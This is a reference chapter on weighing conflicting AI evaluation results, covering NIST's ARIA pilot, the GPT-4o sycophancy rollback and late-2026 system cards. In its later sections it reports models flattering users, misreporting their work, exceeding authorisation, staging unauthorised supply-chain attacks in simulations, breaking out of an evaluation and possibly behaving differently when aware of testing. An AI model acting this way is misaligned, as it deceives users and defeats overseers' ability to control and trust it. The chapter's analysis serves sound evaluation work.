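Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the health assistant misses one in ten late emergencies. In the earlier table, the dose test had no chance of detecting this, the clinicians' reading had a 10% chance and the role-plays had a 99% chance. Taken separately, a clean dose test leaves the probability at 10%, a clean reading lowers it to 9%, and clean role-plays lower it to 0.1%. For rarer failures, the starting guess matters much more. If the worry is that the assistant misses 1 in 100, still ten times the tolerable rate, 50 clean role-plays lower the probability from 10% to only 6.6%. Combining several results in this way assumes that the instruments miss failures independently, which is wrong if they tend to miss the same ones.

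The fifth option is a written safety argument, like the safety case that makers of automated vehicles must document. It can include evidence without a score, such as a tester's doubts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies in the models themselves. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

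The four lines of evidence justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Two of them, experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones, probably depend on Anthropic's ability to detect misalignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which could undermine both. Readers can find this weak point because the argument is written down. The disadvantages are that "unlikely" has no agreed numerical meaning, and that the people who write the argument often work for the company that wants to release the system.

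### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used several of these rules together in the pilot of its ARIA programme, described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals around someone's diet, and planning travel.

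NIST tested at three levels. Model testing used a fixed script of three to eight prompts. In red teaming, people tried, for example, to get an application to reveal a plot twist. In field testing, people used the applications much as they might at home. Seven annotators then judged 508 dialogues, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

NIST combined these results using a measurement tree, a method that Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Branching Out*. Individual answers are at the bottom, and each point above them summarises the points below it by a rule the designers choose. NIST mostly used the mean, but chose the median for the field testers' questionnaires and the maximum at the top, where the three levels meet. The table shows the scores NIST (2025) published for three of the applications, with the average of the levels added for comparison.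 Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Published total (worst level) | Average of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| B, TV series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

Each application did worst at a different level, so leaving out any one level would have lowered one of the totals. This is a good reason to use all three.

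Application C shows the weakness of taking the worst result, because its total comes from a script of eight prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores came from small samples. They suggest that field testers may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real use. NIST's figures allow a partial check, because the annotators also judged the field-test conversations. On the five questions they answered at both levels, their scores averaged 6.30 for the scripted conversations and 2.84 for the field tests. That gap can't come from field testers missing problems, so one of the other two explanations is more likely.

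The choice between mean and median also affected a total. The field testers' five questionnaire items for application B scored 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.0, which gives a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. If NIST had used the mean here, the field-testing score would have been about 3.46, red teaming would have been the worst level, and the total would have been 3.55 instead of 4.29.

The item with a score of 0.0 was about whether the application had revealed spoilers. According to Greenberg and colleagues, this score is also a median, so nearly half of the testers could have reported spoilers without raising it. This makes a median a poor summary of a rare failure. Annotators gave the same application 3.26 for rule violations in field testing and 5.40 in red teaming. However, they also counted cases where the application withheld information it should have given, and a tester who hasn't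 finished a series may not recognise a spoiler.

Annotators often found these violations hard to judge. In the annotations that NIST labels non-calibrated, they answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times, and said 111 times that they could not tell. In the calibrated annotations, they answered "yes" 49 times and "no" 218 times. Violations made up 29% of the clear answers in the first set and 18% in the second. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* describes calibration as a step in which annotators give feedback to refine the process, before a second review checks quality. The two sets may cover different conversations, so the lower figure does not prove that calibration made annotators stricter about what counts as a violation. The counts also do not show how often two annotators disagreed about the same conversation.

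NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because each had a different task and the scores do not yet include uncertainty. It also matched the questions to the quality it wanted to measure only after testing, though it says future rounds can do this during design. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for oversight or certification. NIST division chief Mark Przybocki says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is "often insufficient". The tree is most useful for tracing a high total back to the answers that produced it.

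### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a company overruling the only evaluation that had detected a problem. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback and memory. One change added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

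| Instrument | What it showed | Could it have revealed flattery? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good results, including on behaviour | No test tracked it |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users | The users seemed to like it | Its measures were not detailed enough |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Yes, but nobody explicitly named flattery |
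| Users after release | Behaviour that clearly fell short within days | Yes |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers, and it released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well.

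This gave the A/B test too much weight. One of its measures was the share of thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such ratings. That share would probably rise whether the model had learned to flatter people or had become more helpful. The result was about equally likely either way, so by the Bayesian formula it should hardly have changed the odds that the model was flattering people. The testers' impression was weak evidence, but it was the only evidence OpenAI had about whether the model was doing so.

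The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Staff monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests of flattery to its release process and said behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability could now block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good, but did not say how strong that evidence must be. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

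### How much a tester's unease should count

Whether a release should stop whenever an expert tester feels uneasy depends on how often testers feel uneasy about sound updates. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 of 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers are uneasy about 4 of those 5 and 19 of the 95 sound ones. Stopping every release that makes a tester uneasy would then block 4 faulty updates and 19 sound ones. This is worthwhile if releasing a faulty update does more than about five times as much harm as blocking a sound one.

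A faulty update to a product as widely used as ChatGPT could easily do that much harm. Delays would also be fairly infrequent, since OpenAI had released only five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year.

Blocking a sound update can also do harm, because it leaves users with old faults that the update may have fixed. If one remark can stop a launch, some testers will keep mild doubts to themselves, while others may report every doubt to avoid blame. If testers flagged all 5 faulty updates and 57 of the sound ones, releasing a faulty update would have to be more than 11 times as harmful as blocking a sound one to justify the rule. The GPT-4o testers are well known because they were right. OpenAI hasn't said in its account how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't estimate the rate of false alarms.

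A better rule is that unease triggers a short investigation, such as the blind comparison of paired answers described under expert review. If the investigation confirms 90% of real faults and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, all 23 flagged updates wait a few days, but only about one sound update and three or four of the five faulty ones stay blocked. The developer loses some protection compared with an automatic block, because the investigation may miss a real fault that the testers sensed but couldn't describe.

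### A procedure for conflicting results

Evaluators can make this kind of investigation routine:

1. Before testing, write down which results will block release, including the number of trials and failures, and who will decide.
2. When results conflict, check that the instruments tested the same version in comparable conditions. If they did, assume that at least one has a blind spot.
3. Use the table of failures and instruments to find out which could have detected the suspected failure. Give no weight to clean results from the others.
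4. Run a new test aimed at that failure.
5. If the system passes, release it in stages.
6. Record what remains unknown, who accepted the risk and what would reopen the decision.

The check in step 2 matters because differences in set-up can easily produce a conflict. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analysed about 100,000 published results. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. But only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so most such conflicts go undetected.

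Suppose the health company in our invented example wants to release a new version of its assistant. It has agreed in advance to block the release if the new version misses emergencies at a higher rate than the current version, and to investigate if a clinician is uneasy. The new version passes the dose test and the 50 role-plays, and an AI grader flags fewer of its replayed answers than of the current version's. But two clinicians who have read some of its replayed answers say the new version is too quick to reassure people.

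The dose test includes no worried patients, the actors in the role-plays describe their heart attack symptoms plainly, and the grader often overlooks missing advice. So none of the three good results is very relevant to the clinicians' concern. When asked for examples, the clinicians choose conversations in which the patient plays down a symptom, such as chest pain that he blames on a heavy lunch.

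The evaluators write 200 conversations of this kind, run both versions on them and have clinicians grade the answers. The current version fails to recommend urgent care in 4 conversations and the new one in 18. The difference is too large to be chance, so the new version stays blocked. The current version, which patients are already using, also misses too many emergencies, since its miss rate of 2% is 20 times the tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000. If patients have about 200 such conversations each month, it misses about four emergencies a month.

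The developers retrain the new version, and it passes 200 conversations that they have not seen. The upper limit on its miss rate is 1.5%, or three missed emergencies a month, which is still above the tolerable rate. But waiting is also risky because the current version is probably worse, so a staged release is reasonable.

The first stage covers 10% of traffic for a month and should include about 20 conversations in which a patient plays down an emergency. If clinicians find and read them all, they have an 85% chance of seeing at least one miss if the miss rate is still 9%, but only a 26% chance if it is 1.5%. For a failure this rare, the stage mostly limits harm rather than measuring the rate. It also helps only if someone looks for the right failure, and nobody was measuring flattery during OpenAI's A/B test, which was in effect a first stage.

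Finally, the company records the 1.5% limit and notes that nobody has tested photographs of prescriptions. It names the medical director who accepted the risk and states that one confirmed miss will halt the release.

### System cards in late 2026

The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra covers most of the instruments in this reference. OpenAI reports results on fixed health questions, simulated users with mental-health problems, cases that real users had flagged, and replayed coding tasks. The card also includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses many of the same evaluations for a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, so any blind spots in those evaluations carry over.

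Two tests of GPT-6 Astra had opposite results on whether it stays within its authorised limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents a new test of what a model does when its task is difficult or impossible. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes AISI's simulations, in which the model could carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack by tampering with software that others rely on.

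| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Average of the two | 27% | 15% |
| Worst of the two | 48% | 29% |

Astra looks safer than Sol on both the average and the worst result, but neither shows that Astra did almost five times worse than Sol in AISI's simulations. OpenAI cited its own result to support its claim that Astra is its most aligned model.

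The tests differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. OpenAI designed its test in response to the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke out of an evaluation, so a score of 0% may mainly show that it has fixed that kind of failure. AISI ran its simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards and notes that the model's awareness of a simulation may have affected the results. The instructions' wording could also matter. In the AISI challenges described in the section on replay, explicit instructions almost eliminated attacks on outside systems, but Eastern Eye reports that in some of the supply-chain tests Astra attacked even after AISI had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. The next step would be to change one of these features at a time.

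Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports regressions alongside improvements instead of combining them into one total. In long conversations, the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. When working as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Anthropic released it with safeguards and temporarily widened the margin against attempts to get past them because of the model's computer-security capabilities. The company is still working to make these safeguards block fewer harmless requests.

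Anthropic's reasoning about weapons resembles a weakest-link rule. It judged that Opus 5.5 falls below its threshold for helping to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, partly because the model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Claude Mythos 5.1. This reasoning is sensible if the weaknesses would stop a project, but mistaken if a skilled user could make up for them.

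Incidents can also change an overall judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because the company had become less certain after incidents during computer-security evaluations.

These cards often lack a precise rule for the decision. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic's threshold judgements come down to "vibes", although he thinks most of the decisions are good. For biological risks, he asks what score would have crossed the threshold. He also disputes the company's conclusion about AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerns a related internal model, so it is not conclusive. But the card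 for Opus 5.5 treats a sustained doubling of the pace as an important sign, and a doubling falls between METR's best estimate and its upper limit. A threshold rule needs to specify in advance which of the two counts.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a launch that tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

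The model had also improved and was less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. An average of usefulness and safety might have favoured release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged a trade-off but said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work honestly.

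Like GPT-4o, GPT-6.1 Astra was better in some ways and worse in its behaviour, but this time OpenAI did not release the model. The warning about GPT-4o was only testers' vague impression, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra had measurably declined on safety tests. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will stop a launch over a measured decline, but much weaker evidence that it would now act on testers' unease. The press reports don't give the threshold for release or say whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results.

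Developers sometimes delay training for reasons other than test results. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 as a precaution, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the base model after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, look for the cause of the problems and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with wider monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section called "Blocker Deception". Good results on the evaluations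 that GPT-6.1 Astra failed would mean little if OpenAI had trained the new model on similar tasks, as with the herb questions under expert review.
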